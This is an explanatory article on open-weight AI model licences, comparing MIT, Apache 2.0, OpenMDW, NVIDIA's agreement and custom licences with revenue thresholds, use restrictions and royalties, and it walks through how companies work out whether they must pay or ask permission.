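# Open-weight model licences and their effect on use, misuse and accountability

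## What a model licence covers and who is bound by it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The developer publishes the parameters with a licence that sets out who may use them and on what terms. Some developers use short, standard software licences that allow almost anything. Others write licences for their own models, with limits based on the size of the user's business or the purpose of the use. In 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI went further and began asking large cloud companies for a share of what they earn by running its model.

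Standard software licences are still the most common. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, as of January 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow any use if the user keeps certain notices. Another 17.8% had a developer's own licence that listed forbidden uses, and 15% had no explicit licence.

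### Weights and the downloaded copy

A model is stored as a set of files made up almost entirely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, defines an AI model as the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the parameters, which include the weights, and the code that runs them. Weights do nothing without that code, but the code is usually easy to get. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without an account with the developer or a connection to it.

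A company that keeps its model on its own servers, by contrast, can monitor how customers use it, limit their usage rate, cut them off, improve the safeguards quickly or withdraw the product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against releasing the weights of the most capable systems, lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over every downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can retrain it, remove its safety behaviour and pass the result on without telling anyone.

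A hub such as Hugging Face can make a model hard for casual users to find by deleting it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a motivated person can still get a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version. Some developers are trying to embed watermarks in a model's output, or fingerprints that link a modified model to its source. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. It also suggests monitoring abuse of comparable hosted models as a rough guide to what people do with the downloaded ones.

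After releasing a model's weights, a developer has mostly legal control over them. A licence at best gives the developer a claim against someone who broke the terms, provided the developer finds out, but it cannot stop the model from running.

### Open weights and open source

Many downloadable models that people call "open source" do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of the term. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria for software licences. The sixth, the most relevant here, forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. OSI's own examples are licences that bar a program from use in a business or in genetic research, and OSI explains that it wants commercial users to join the community. The definition also forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and royalties when someone sells the software as part of a larger package. Every later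 recipient must get the same rights without signing anything further. A model licence that bans military use or requires companies above a certain revenue to get a separate agreement does not meet this definition, whatever its other terms.

That definition was made for programs, and a program's source code is what a programmer would edit to change it. Weights have no obvious equivalent. OSI therefore wrote a second text, the Open Source AI Definition. It keeps the same spirit in the form of four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. It then adds a list of what the developer must publish so that people can exercise those freedoms:

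- the parameters;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", meaning a description of all the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release all their training data. Critics hold that anything short of full access undermines reproducibility and security. OSI replies in its FAQ that the law often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, and that requiring full publication would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The definition still excludes most well-known models. When volunteers tried it out, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

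A model can therefore have an open-source licence without being open-source AI. Half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 report by Mozilla have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI. Usage of the terms is also unsettled. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on how open-source principles apply to weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the word "open" often overstates how much a developer has disclosed. A firm that wants to use a model has to read the licence, because it can learn very little from the label on the download page.

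### Four legal tools

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work, and a copyright licence gives others permission to do some of those things. The right holds against everybody, including people who never read the licence, so by default only the owner may copy a file that comes without one. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) warn in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that this default can apply even to work labelled "MIT" if the licence text is missing. A model with many contributors may also involve many permissions. Under Apache 2.0, as the law journal article *Licence Profile* explains, the grant comes from each contributor, roughly anyone who owns copyright in some part of the work. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is an open legal question.

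A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, but it can regulate almost anything, including conduct that copyright does not cover. Whoever enforces it must show that the other side agreed. A signature or a click on "I accept" is normally enough. American courts have been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link the user had no reason to notice, and Chae and colleagues see this as a weakness of many acceptable use policies, the lists of forbidden uses that developers publish. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the models' licences nor their documentation pages mention it. Open-source licences largely avoid the problem by relying on copyright. OSI's software definition excludes licences that depend on a click, because software is also distributed in ways that make it impossible to require one.

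A developer with a patent on a method for running models quickly could, in principle, let people copy its weights and still object when they use the method. To prevent this, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) includes an express patent licence alongside the copyright one. The MIT licence does not mention patents.

Trademarks protect names and logos that show where a product comes from. Permission to copy a model does not by itself allow users to trade under its developer's name, and Apache 2.0 withholds that right except where a user needs the name to describe the origin of the work. Some developers of open-weight models instead want users to display their name or logo. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, an alert for companies, lists branding requirements among the terms that businesses may find in custom licences.

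### Conditions and promises

Most model licences mix permission and agreement in one document, so it matters which kind of term a user has broken. American law distinguishes conditions from promises, which lawyers call covenants. "You may distribute this model provided that you include this notice" is a condition, so someone who leaves out the notice has no permission to distribute, and the copying itself may be unlawful. "You agree not to use this model to send spam" is a promise, so someone who sends spam has broken the agreement but still had permission to copy the model.

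The remedies available to the owner depend on whether the claim is for breach of contract or copyright infringement. For breach of contract, a court usually awards enough money to put the owner in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed, which may be close to nothing for a model that was released for free. For copyright infringement, an American court can order the infringer to stop, impound copies and award up to $150,000 per work without proof of actual loss, according to Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses*.

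The leading open-source case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for programming the chips in model locomotives. A commercial competitor copied some of the files and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the record of changes, all of which the licence required. The trial court saw at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit disagreed on appeal, because the licence granted its rights "provided that" the user did certain things, and under California law those words normally create a condition. It made no difference that the software was free, since credit brings users and contributors to a project and has economic value.

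Two years later the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeal court, limited when breaking a licence infringes copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the publisher of the game World of Warcraft tried to use copyright against the seller of a program that played the game automatically, which the terms of use prohibited. The court held that the ban was only a promise, because nothing in the text made permission to play depend on it, and because courts applying the relevant state law treat ambiguous terms as promises where they can. It also held that a breach infringes copyright only if it involves one of the rights that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distribution. The opinion borrows an example from an earlier case: a person may make one copy of a book but may not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only break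 the contract.

Neither court was dealing with an AI model, and courts elsewhere need not follow them. Under their reasoning, though, a duty to keep notices when passing on weights looks like a condition that copyright can enforce, while a ban on producing disinformation looks like a promise, even if the drafter writes "provided that" in front of it. A developer could reply that every forbidden use involves copying, because running a model copies the weights into the computer's memory. The Ninth Circuit rejected much the same argument about the game because it would let software owners turn any conduct they dislike into infringement.

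### From the developer to the end user

Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a convenient example because many companies already handle it. Moonshot wrote the licence and grants the permissions. The licence resembles the MIT licence but also requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement.

A hub that stores model files has its own terms of service with the people who upload and download them. These terms exist alongside the model licence, and the hub does not normally become the licensor of the files.

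A modifier, such as a start-up that trains K3 further on legal documents, relies on Moonshot's licence for permission to copy and alter the weights. Anyone who downloads the start-up's version must follow both the start-up's terms for what it added and Moonshot's terms for the underlying model.

Hosting companies run the model on their own machines and sell access to it, a business known as model as a service (MaaS). Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, a Chinese business report on K3's spread abroad, describes how the cloud company DigitalOcean chose hardware for K3, tuned the software that serves it and tested the result against Moonshot's benchmarks. DigitalOcean needs the licence because it holds a copy of the model. A host whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months also needs the separate agreement. The legal position is clearest for these hosts because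 both sides have negotiated and signed. API resellers look much the same to a customer, but they hold no weights and only forward requests to a company that runs the model. They have accepted only their supplier's terms.

An application builder that calls a host's service has agreed to the host's terms and has probably never opened Moonshot's licence. Cooley notes that such a host may offer support and contractual protection. A builder that downloads the weights instead becomes a licensee, and it may have nobody to compensate it if the model's output infringes someone's rights or causes harm.

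The end user has accepted the application's terms, if any, which makes it harder for model developers to control how people use their models. The acceptable use policy is part of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, so it covers a host or builder that takes a copy of the model. Someone who uses the builder's app has made no agreement with Meta. The policy applies to that person only if the companies in between have repeated it in their own terms, and any of them could leave it out.

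### Families of licences

Researchers sort model licences in different ways. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), for instance, puts the Llama and Gemma licences in one group and the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which permit modification but forbid listed harmful uses, in another. Sorting them by what the developer wants in return is more useful to someone who has to comply. These groups overlap, and Llama 4 belongs to two of them.

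Developers also move between licence families. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (August 2026), a comparison of Chinese developers' terms, reports that MiniMax barred commercial use of its M2.7 model and then allowed it for M3, subject to a revenue threshold. Alibaba released the small Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but set a threshold for its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Royalties are the newest family and so far come from separate deals. A host that crosses K3's threshold must negotiate with Moonshot, which has sought a share of up to 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google as an opening position.

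| Family | What the recipient may do | What the developer wants in return | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Use, change and sell for any purpose | Licence text and notices stay with the copies | DeepSeek V4-Pro (MIT); Qwen3.8-27B (Apache 2.0) |
| Custom with thresholds | Use commercially below a set size | A separate agreement above it | Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 ($20 million in revenue); Llama 4 (700 million monthly users) |
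| Custom with use restrictions | Use for anything not on a list | Compliance with the list | BLOOM (RAIL); Llama 4 |
| Non-commercial | Research and other unpaid use | No commercial use | MiniMax M2.7; models under Creative Commons BY-NC |
| Royalty-bearing | Sell access on negotiated terms | A share of the revenue | Kimi K3 on some smaller cloud platforms |

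## What Apache 2.0 and MIT allow

A company that downloads a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT may run it, change it, build a product on it and sell that product without paying the developer or asking permission. The two licences differ mainly on patents and on what a user must do when passing on copies. The MIT text dates from the 1980s, and the Apache Software Foundation published version 2.0 of its licence in January 2004. Their drafters had source code in mind, and some of the wording fits model weights badly.

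### The grants in Apache 2.0

The *Apache License 2.0* (2004), listed in SPDX's standard catalogue of licence texts, grants a copyright licence and a patent licence. The copyright licence lets the user reproduce the work, prepare derivative works, display and perform it in public, sublicense it and distribute it. For weights, reproduction includes downloading the files and loading the model into a server's memory. The right to prepare derivative works matters for fine-tuning, or training the model further on new data. Every contributor grants this licence directly to whoever uses the work, so a company that got the files from a mirror site has the same permission as one that got them from the developer.

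Under Apache 2.0, a contributor licenses only the patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the work. Suppose a developer has one patent on a calculation that the model performs every time it runs, and another on an optional method for serving answers faster. The licence should cover the calculation, because nobody can run the model without it, but probably not the optional method. It does not cover patents held by anyone who did not contribute.

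Under Apache 2.0, a user who files a lawsuit alleging that the work infringes a patent loses the patent licence. This applies whoever the user sues, and it includes counterclaims, so a company that makes such a claim only after being sued also loses the licence. Apache 2.0 treats a company and everything under common control with it as one user, which suggests that a suit by a sister company has the same effect. The copyright licence survives, so the company may go on copying the model, but contributors can now sue it over their patents.

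### Passing on copies

Anyone who passes on the model, changed or not, has to do up to four things:

- give recipients the licence text;
- make any modified files carry a prominent notice of the change;
- keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form of a derivative work;
- if the model came with a text file called NOTICE, reproduce its attribution notices somewhere readable.

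Apache 2.0 requires modified files themselves to carry a notice of the change. A programmer can put one in a comment at the top of a source file, but weights files have no comments, and fine-tuning often changes all of them at once. The widely used safetensors format has a metadata field that could hold the notice. Most people would look for it in the model card, the page describing the model, but a notice there alone would not meet the requirement.

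A host that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers gives nobody a copy, so it doesn't have to pass on the licence or notices. Anyone who modifies a model and distributes the result may put their own terms, however restrictive, on the changes or on the changed model as a whole, provided they still meet the original licence's conditions. They may say that their model derives from Qwen, for example, but Apache 2.0's trademark clause gives them no right to sell it under Alibaba's brand.

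### "As is" and "irrevocable"

The developer supplies the weights "as is", with no warranty that it owns them or that they don't infringe anyone's rights. It is also not liable to the user for damage unless the law requires it, for example after deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Liability law determines whether this protects the developer against an injured third party who never accepted the licence. A host may sell its customers its own warranty or indemnity, but it does so at its own risk and must compensate the contributors if its promise leads to claims against them.

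Apache 2.0's copyright and patent licences are perpetual and irrevocable, apart from the lawsuit clause that ends the patent licence. If Alibaba moved Qwen3.8-27B to a paid licence, people who had the Apache version could keep using it and passing it on, and new users could still get it from them. Alibaba could only stop offering that version itself and choose other terms for its next model. Irrevocability does not protect a distributor who removes the notices, because permission to distribute depends on keeping them.

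### What MIT leaves out

The MIT licence is a few short paragraphs long. It gives anyone who obtains a copy free permission to use, modify, distribute and sell the software without restriction, provided only that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. People who modify the software do not have to say what they changed. The disclaimer of warranty and liability is similar in effect to Apache's. The licence does not state that it is irrevocable, so a user would have to rely on general law if the licensor tried to withdraw it.

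The more important difference is that Apache 2.0 expressly grants patent rights and MIT does not. If a developer released a model under MIT and then sued a user over a patented method inside it, the user would argue that permission to use and sell the software implies permission to use any patents this requires. Many open-source lawyers accept that argument, but the user would still have to persuade a court, while an Apache user could rely on the patent clause. The difference matters most when the developer has a large patent portfolio and hardly at all when it has none. MIT also has an advantage for users, since a licensee who sues over patents loses no rights under the licence.

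### Source form and derivative works

Apache 2.0 defines source form as "the preferred form for making modifications" and object form as anything produced by mechanically transforming the source, such as compiled code. People who adapt a model nearly always start from its weights, so the weights seem to be source. A compressed copy with less precise numbers would then be object form. On another view, the weights are the compiled product and the source is the training data and code, in which case almost nobody publishes source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that OSI's definition requires. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the European Open Source AI Index records an Apache licence on the weights alone.

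Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to publish source, and it grants the same rights in source and object form. Whether model weights count as source therefore affects only the duty to keep notices in the source form, and distributors have to include the licence text either way. Under a licence that requires people to publish their source, the classification would decide what a modifier has to release.

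It is less clear whether a fine-tuned model is a derivative work. Apache 2.0 defines that as a work based on the original whose changes amount, as a whole, to "an original work of authorship". In fine-tuning, software adjusts the numbers while a person chooses the data and settings, and a lawyer could doubt that this is authorship. The doubt matters little to the modifier, because the licence also allows distribution of the original work "with or without modifications". An adapter is a small file of extra weights that users load alongside the original model. The definition excludes works that remain separable from the original, so someone who publishes only the adapter probably has no obligations to the developer. If they merge the adapter into the weights and publish the result, the conditions on redistribution apply.

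A bigger weakness is that all of Apache 2.0's terms, including the patent licence, apply only to works of authorship. If a court held that weights have no author, the copyright conditions would have nothing to apply to, and a patent owner could argue that the patent licence did not apply either. A court would probably resist the patent argument, since a developer that labels its weights "Apache 2.0" plainly means to license them.

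### Training on a model's outputs

In distillation, a laboratory trains a new model on an existing model's answers to its questions. The new model contains none of the existing model's files, and neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT mentions outputs. To bring the new model under either licence, the original developer would have to show that the new model derives from weights it does not contain. That argument looks weak, and winning it would achieve little, because both licences let people make and sell derivative works. At most, the developer could require the laboratory to include the notices the licence calls for.

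Dolan (2026) notes in *For Approval*, a submission to OSI on behalf of the Linux Foundation, that commercial providers have written terms restricting what customers do with model outputs, while the standard open-source licences generally don't address outputs. A developer that wants to stop distillation therefore needs terms beyond those in Apache 2.0 or MIT.

### OpenMDW

In 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, published its own licence for models, the Open Model, Data and Weights licence (OpenMDW). Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft worked on it, according to *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*, a post on Hugging Face. Dolan reports that academic researchers had struggled to work out which licence to use for each part of a release.

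OpenMDW covers "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their architecture and parameters, and any data, documentation and software the developer supplies under the same agreement. Users may deal in all of it without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. This breadth is useful because nobody yet knows which legal regime protects models, if any does, according to a participant quoted in *For Approval* (Colagioia, 2026). People who pass on copies must keep the licence text and the notices of origin. The licence places no restrictions on outputs. Unlike MIT, it also states that anyone who exercises the rights accepts the agreement, which gives the developer an argument in contract if a copyright claim fails.

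Version 1.0 ended the licence of any user who sued over patents in the materials. Version 1.1, released on 28 May 2026, extended this to copyright suits, with an exception for suits filed in response to one against the user. Under both versions the user loses all rights under the agreement, whereas Apache 2.0 ends only the patent licence.

Dolan attributes the change to developers training models on large bodies of existing work, which makes anyone who claims that a model infringes their rights more likely to rely on copyright than on a patent. Dolan thinks users should not be able to rely on a model's licence while arguing in court that the model is unlawful.

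The change caused a long argument on OSI's licence review list. In *For Approval*, Fontana (2026), of the software company Red Hat, imagined an open-source programmer who believes that a model infringes her copyright. If she sues, she loses her licence to the model and to any code that came with it. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer whose emails Dolan quotes and replies to, objected that a company can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists, but copyright infringement requires copying, so the clause would protect a developer that had deliberately copied someone's work. In her example, which doesn't involve training data, a model developer ships someone's MIT-licensed component without its notice, and the component's owner has to give up the model to sue.

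Dolan answered that the owner keeps every remedy, including an injunction that could stop distribution, and would hardly want to build on a model she believes was made from stolen work. That answer works well for a programmer who can switch to another model in an afternoon, but much less well for a company that has already built a product on the model and then finds its own code in the release. The clause doesn't bar that company from suing, but it makes suing expensive. It is also unclear whether someone "voluntarily" participates in a suit by being a member of a class action and never opting out.

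Two other passages drew objections. The text does not define a release, so Fontana worried that a suit over one model might end the licence to another model's documentation. Dolan replied that each supply of materials is its own agreement and suggested that developers list the contents. The text also makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Dolan calls this a disclaimer, but Chestek thinks a court could read it as a duty, and failing to meet it could put the licence at risk. Correcting the text would not help users of existing releases, since models keep the licence they shipped with.

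In *For Approval*, Duan, who drafted the competing ModelGo licences, disliked the copyright clause but thought one more open licence would do no harm. The discussion was still going on at the end of August.

*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a blog post signed "cross" that the OpenMDW project published on 31 August 2026, counted 48 release groups from 12 publisher groups using the project's own licence. The project searched model hubs, licence files and announcements, and counted a release only if it could tie the weights to OpenMDW 1.0 or 1.1. It left out compressed copies and third-party mirrors, which would have inflated the total. The project has an interest in the result, but its method is stricter than counting the licence labels on model pages. Those labels can differ from the licence in the repository, as the one for BAAI's OpenSeek-Small-v1 has at times. NVIDIA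 accounts for 30 of the 48 release groups.

### The NVIDIA Open Model Agreement

NVIDIA (2026) published the Open Model Agreement, dated 2 April, shortly before adopting OpenMDW 1.1 for future releases in four of its model families. Much of the agreement is Apache 2.0 with "learnt weights", checkpoints and parameters added to the definition of the work. It allows commercial use, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs.

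The changes favour NVIDIA. They remove Apache's separate patent licence, and the remaining grant lists only the kinds of right that copyright covers. A user who sues anyone over patents or copyright in the model or one of its outputs, even in a counterclaim, loses the whole licence. An illustrator who uses the model and sues over a picture it produced would lose the right to use the model, but would keep that right under OpenMDW.

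The indemnity clause is the most likely to worry a company's lawyers. It requires the user to cover NVIDIA against any third-party claim related to the user's use or distribution of the model or its outputs. The user must also comply with export and sanctions law, and courts in Santa Clara County, California, hear disputes under Delaware law. NVIDIA has other licences with very similar names, so a company should check which one came with its copy.

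| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express patent licence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits that cost the user rights | None | Patent suits over the work | Patent or copyright suits over the materials, unless in reply to a suit | Patent or copyright suits over the model or its outputs |
| What the user then loses | Nothing | The patent licence | Everything | Everything |
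| Statement of changes | No | Yes | No | No |
| User indemnifies the developer | No | Only for warranties the user adds | No | Yes, for claims from its own use or distribution |

### What a permissive licence cannot do

A developer that releases a model under MIT or Apache 2.0 cannot charge for its use. It can sell hosting, support or the download, but the first buyer can give copies away. It cannot set different terms for large users such as Microsoft, forbid military use or any other purpose, or recall a copy. To get any of these powers, the developer has to change the terms, as Moonshot did when it added a revenue clause to the MIT wording. The result is a custom licence, even if it keeps the original name.

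Some developers publish a usage policy alongside a standard licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) described them as available under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy". OpenAI's help page goes further and makes the broad Apache permissions "subject to" the policy.

OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss-120b is two sentences long. Its text appears in *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, a correction to the file on Hugging Face by dkundel-openai and Enes. In one sentence, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically. The other contains the only obligation: "By using OpenAI gpt-oss-120b, you agree to comply with all applicable law."

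OpenAI's separate usage policy probably does not limit the Apache licence. Apache 2.0 defines "License" as its sections 1 to 9 and makes the grant subject to those terms, so a user who ignores the policy has not broken a condition of the copyright licence. OpenAI could still argue that the user agreed to the policy as a contract. It would have to show that the user had notice of the policy, which is difficult if the user got the model from someone else, because Apache 2.0 does not require distributors to pass on a usage policy.

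OpenAI could also argue that the words "subject to" on its help page mean it never offered the weights on Apache terms alone. Even if a court agreed, the ruling would not affect users who obey the law, and those who break it would already answer to the authorities or the victim. At most, OpenAI would gain its own contract claim, but it could show little loss. OpenAI has a form for reporting gpt-oss content that violates its policies, but it has no account to close when the model runs on somebody else's machine.

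## Working out whether you must pay or ask permission

A company can use a model released under MIT or Apache 2.0 without paying the developer or asking permission. Under a custom licence, it may have to sign an agreement first, depending on the version of the model, what the company sells, how much revenue it or its corporate group has and, for a few models, which country it is in. Most companies that check will find they don't need to ask. Those that do are mainly businesses that sell access to the model itself, but developers measure company size so differently that a firm may be free to use one model and need permission for another.

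### Falcon's royalty

Charging for downloadable weights predates Kimi K3. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released its Falcon models under a licence that copied much of Apache 2.0 and added a royalty. Anyone who wanted to earn money with Falcon had to apply in writing. TII would set the royalty percentage when it gave permission, and the rate was 10% if it named none (TII, 2023).

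The default royalty was 10% of the portion of attributable revenue above $1 million. Each year, on the anniversary of the permission, the user had to report all revenue from the previous twelve months that came "directly or indirectly" from using the model. Payment was due within 30 days. A company with $50 million of such revenue would have paid 10% of $49 million, or $4.9 million.

Deciding which revenue came from the model would have been the hard part. Suppose an accounting program gains a Falcon assistant and its price stays the same. Some customers may renew because of the assistant, but nobody knows how many. The licence required permission only where a company expected revenue directly attributable to Falcon, but a company with permission also had to report indirect revenue. The licence included no method for measuring indirect revenue and gave TII no right to inspect the company's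 books.

Falcon's terms on distillation went further than most current ones. They counted a model trained on Falcon's outputs as a derivative work, so a laboratory could not avoid the royalty by distilling Falcon into a new model. Users without commercial permission who distributed a modified version had to keep the same licence and publish the source, which the licence defined to include training datasets.

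TII dropped the royalty within the month. On 31 May 2023, TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced that the largest model was available under Apache 2.0 for commercial and research use, and cited global demand for inclusive access to AI. The first payments would have fallen due a year after the first permissions, so none ever did. The Falcon 40B royalty is therefore a precedent for how to draft a royalty, but it gives no evidence on whether one can be collected.

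### Finding the licence of the exact checkpoint

Developers attach licences to checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, so models that share a brand name can have different terms. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 generation has at least three sets of terms. Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is under the Qwen Community License 1.0, and the largest model is under the Qwen3.8-Max licence. The weights under the Qwen3.8-Max licence are called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, while Qwen, Alibaba's model team, uses the name Qwen3.8-Max for the version on its own cloud, which has extra features such as image input. Someone who looks for a download called Qwen3.8-Max could easily read the terms of a different model.

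The title of a licence is a poor guide too. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a "Modified MIT License", which adds one paragraph requiring very large products to display the model's name. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) has the same title, but it withdraws every right from anyone whose company has global consolidated revenue above $20 million a month. The limit also applies to the revenue of a user's employer, so it apparently excludes an engineer at a large bank who tries the model at home on a personal project. Software that sorts licences automatically may not help. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licence texts, files the K2 licence from Moonshot AI (2025) under "Permissive", so a company that relied on the category would miss the duty to display the name.

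Some licence files contain the text of more than one licence. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*, a help page from a company that sells MiniMax licences, corrects a common mistake about the music model MiniMax Music 3. The model's licence file mentions Apache 2.0, so some users conclude that the model is free for any use. But Apache 2.0 applies only to Qwen3-8B, the base model that MiniMax fine-tuned. Music 3 itself has a community licence with a revenue threshold.

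Terms can also change from one release to the next. A company whose lawyers have cleared Moonshot's Kimi K3 still has to check the licence file for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro before it switches. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and its announcement calls the model open-weight. Its documentation labels the model "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight", which is not the name of any standard licence, so a company has to read the licence file that comes with the weights. It can't infer the terms from Mistral's earlier models either. According to IntuitionLabs' September 2026 comparison of commercial terms for open-weight models, Mistral models under one of its licences, the MNPL, need a separate licence for any commercial supply, however small the supplier.

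### Classifying the business

Most of the newer custom licences distinguish between companies that use a model themselves, companies that build it into a product and companies that sell access to it. Moonshot AI's K3 licence, included on the *Kimi-K3* download page, is one example.

Internal use needs no agreement. The licence defines it as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its underlying capabilities available to third parties. This covers a bank whose staff use K3 to check code or summarise reports. If the bank puts K3 behind a chat window for account holders, the use is no longer internal because those customers receive its outputs. On a strict reading, the same could apply to letters that K3 drafts and the bank posts. Losing the exemption usually makes little difference, though, because the bank would still need an agreement only if it or an affiliate also sold access to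 models.

K3's licence calls that business "Model as a Service". It means letting a third party run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Anyone who types into a chat window controls the inputs to some extent, so this definition alone could cover every chatbot. Moonshot therefore excludes end-user products in which the model works only inside "specific features or harnesses". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. A travel site's booking assistant and a coding agent should both fall within the exclusion. A general chat app that passes each question straight to K3 is harder to place, because it offers little besides the model.

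The licence also excludes companies that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to whichever host they choose, is probably in this position. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers on the day Moonshot released the weights. Those providers hold copies of the model, so they would have to check their own revenue.

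Large groups could easily overlook how widely this wording applies. A company meets the description if it or any affiliate "operates a Model as a Service business", even if that business doesn't sell access to K3. This includes a cloud company that sells access only to other developers' models and wants K3 just for the help assistant in its control panel. If its group is also above the revenue threshold, the company needs a separate agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". So does a sister company that runs an online shop and wants K3 to answer shoppers' questions.

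Some uses need no negotiation. Internal use is exempt even for the largest cloud group. So is any use of K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner", so the shop could buy access from a certified host instead of downloading the weights. Buying from other hosts may be less safe. IntuitionLabs warns that a cloud company's standard contract does not satisfy a developer's separate user threshold or naming duty. A builder without a copy of the weights is bound by its host's contract, but that contract may pass on the developer's conditions, so it is worth reading.

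Alibaba adds another kind of business, the "AI Work Assistant". Qwen's published licence for Flash-Next defines this as an independent AI product designed mainly for coding or office productivity, such as Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork. It excludes single-purpose tools such as translators, assistants for other fields such as shopping, and assistants that are only a feature of a product with a different main purpose. Huxiu reports the same category and examples in the Qwen3.8-Max licence. A start-up that sells a coding agent can therefore build on K3 without asking Moonshot, but Alibaba wants such companies to contact it.

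The definition is unclear about older office software, such as a word processor that gains a Qwen assistant. The assistant is a feature of a larger product, so it falls outside the definition only if the product's primary purpose "is not AI-assisted coding or office productivity". The word processor's maker needs a licence if "AI-assisted" describes only coding, because the product's primary purpose is office productivity, but not if it describes both activities. Flash-Next's definition of model as a service is also wider than K3's, because it excludes relaying but does not expressly exclude products with a model embedded in them.

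Amazon released its coding model Ergo on 1 December 2026 with the simplest version of the test. *Amazon Ergo*, a German article on the licence (Cornelißen, 2026), says the threshold applies only to hosting providers, which are companies that offer models to others through an API or a hosted endpoint. A company of any size that uses Ergo for its own features, such as a support chat in its software, does not need a contract with Amazon.

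MiniMax's terms depend instead on whether the use is commercial. For M2.7, MiniMax (2026) prohibited all commercial use without prior written authorisation. Individuals could run the model on their own machines for coding or experiments, and universities could use it for non-commercial research. The M3 licence keeps the same definition of commercial use, any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", but requires authorisation for it only above a revenue threshold.

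That definition fits a bank's internal use badly. The M3 licence has no exemption for internal use, and a bank hopes for some commercial advantage from nearly everything its staff do. The bank could argue that the duties apply only to commercial use "for your products or services", and that summarising its own reports is neither a product nor a service. Huxiu reports that developers welcomed the change from M2.7 but that some still found the definition vague. The licence's opening grant also covers only "non-commercial purposes", so the permission for small businesses to sell products is only implied by the clause requiring them to send a notice. MiniMax plainly means to allow such sales, and a court would very probably read the licence that way.

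### Counting the revenue

K3's threshold is $20 million in revenue from all sources, including the revenue of the licensee's affiliates. Huxiu gives the example of a start-up with revenue of $19 million a year, all from selling access to models, which is below the threshold. A cloud group with revenue of $10 billion a year exceeds it on the first day it offers K3, even if it has not yet earned anything from the model.

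The period is "any consecutive 12 months", so a host cannot rely on its annual accounts. For example, a host might take in $8 million and then $11 million in the two halves of one year, and $10 million and then $9 million in the next. Each calendar year totals $19 million, but the twelve months from July to June total $21 million, so the host needed an agreement before the second year was half over. On a literal reading, "any" also sets no end date, so a company that crossed the threshold once and then shrank would still meet the condition. Moonshot might not insist on this, but a company in that position should get an answer in writing.

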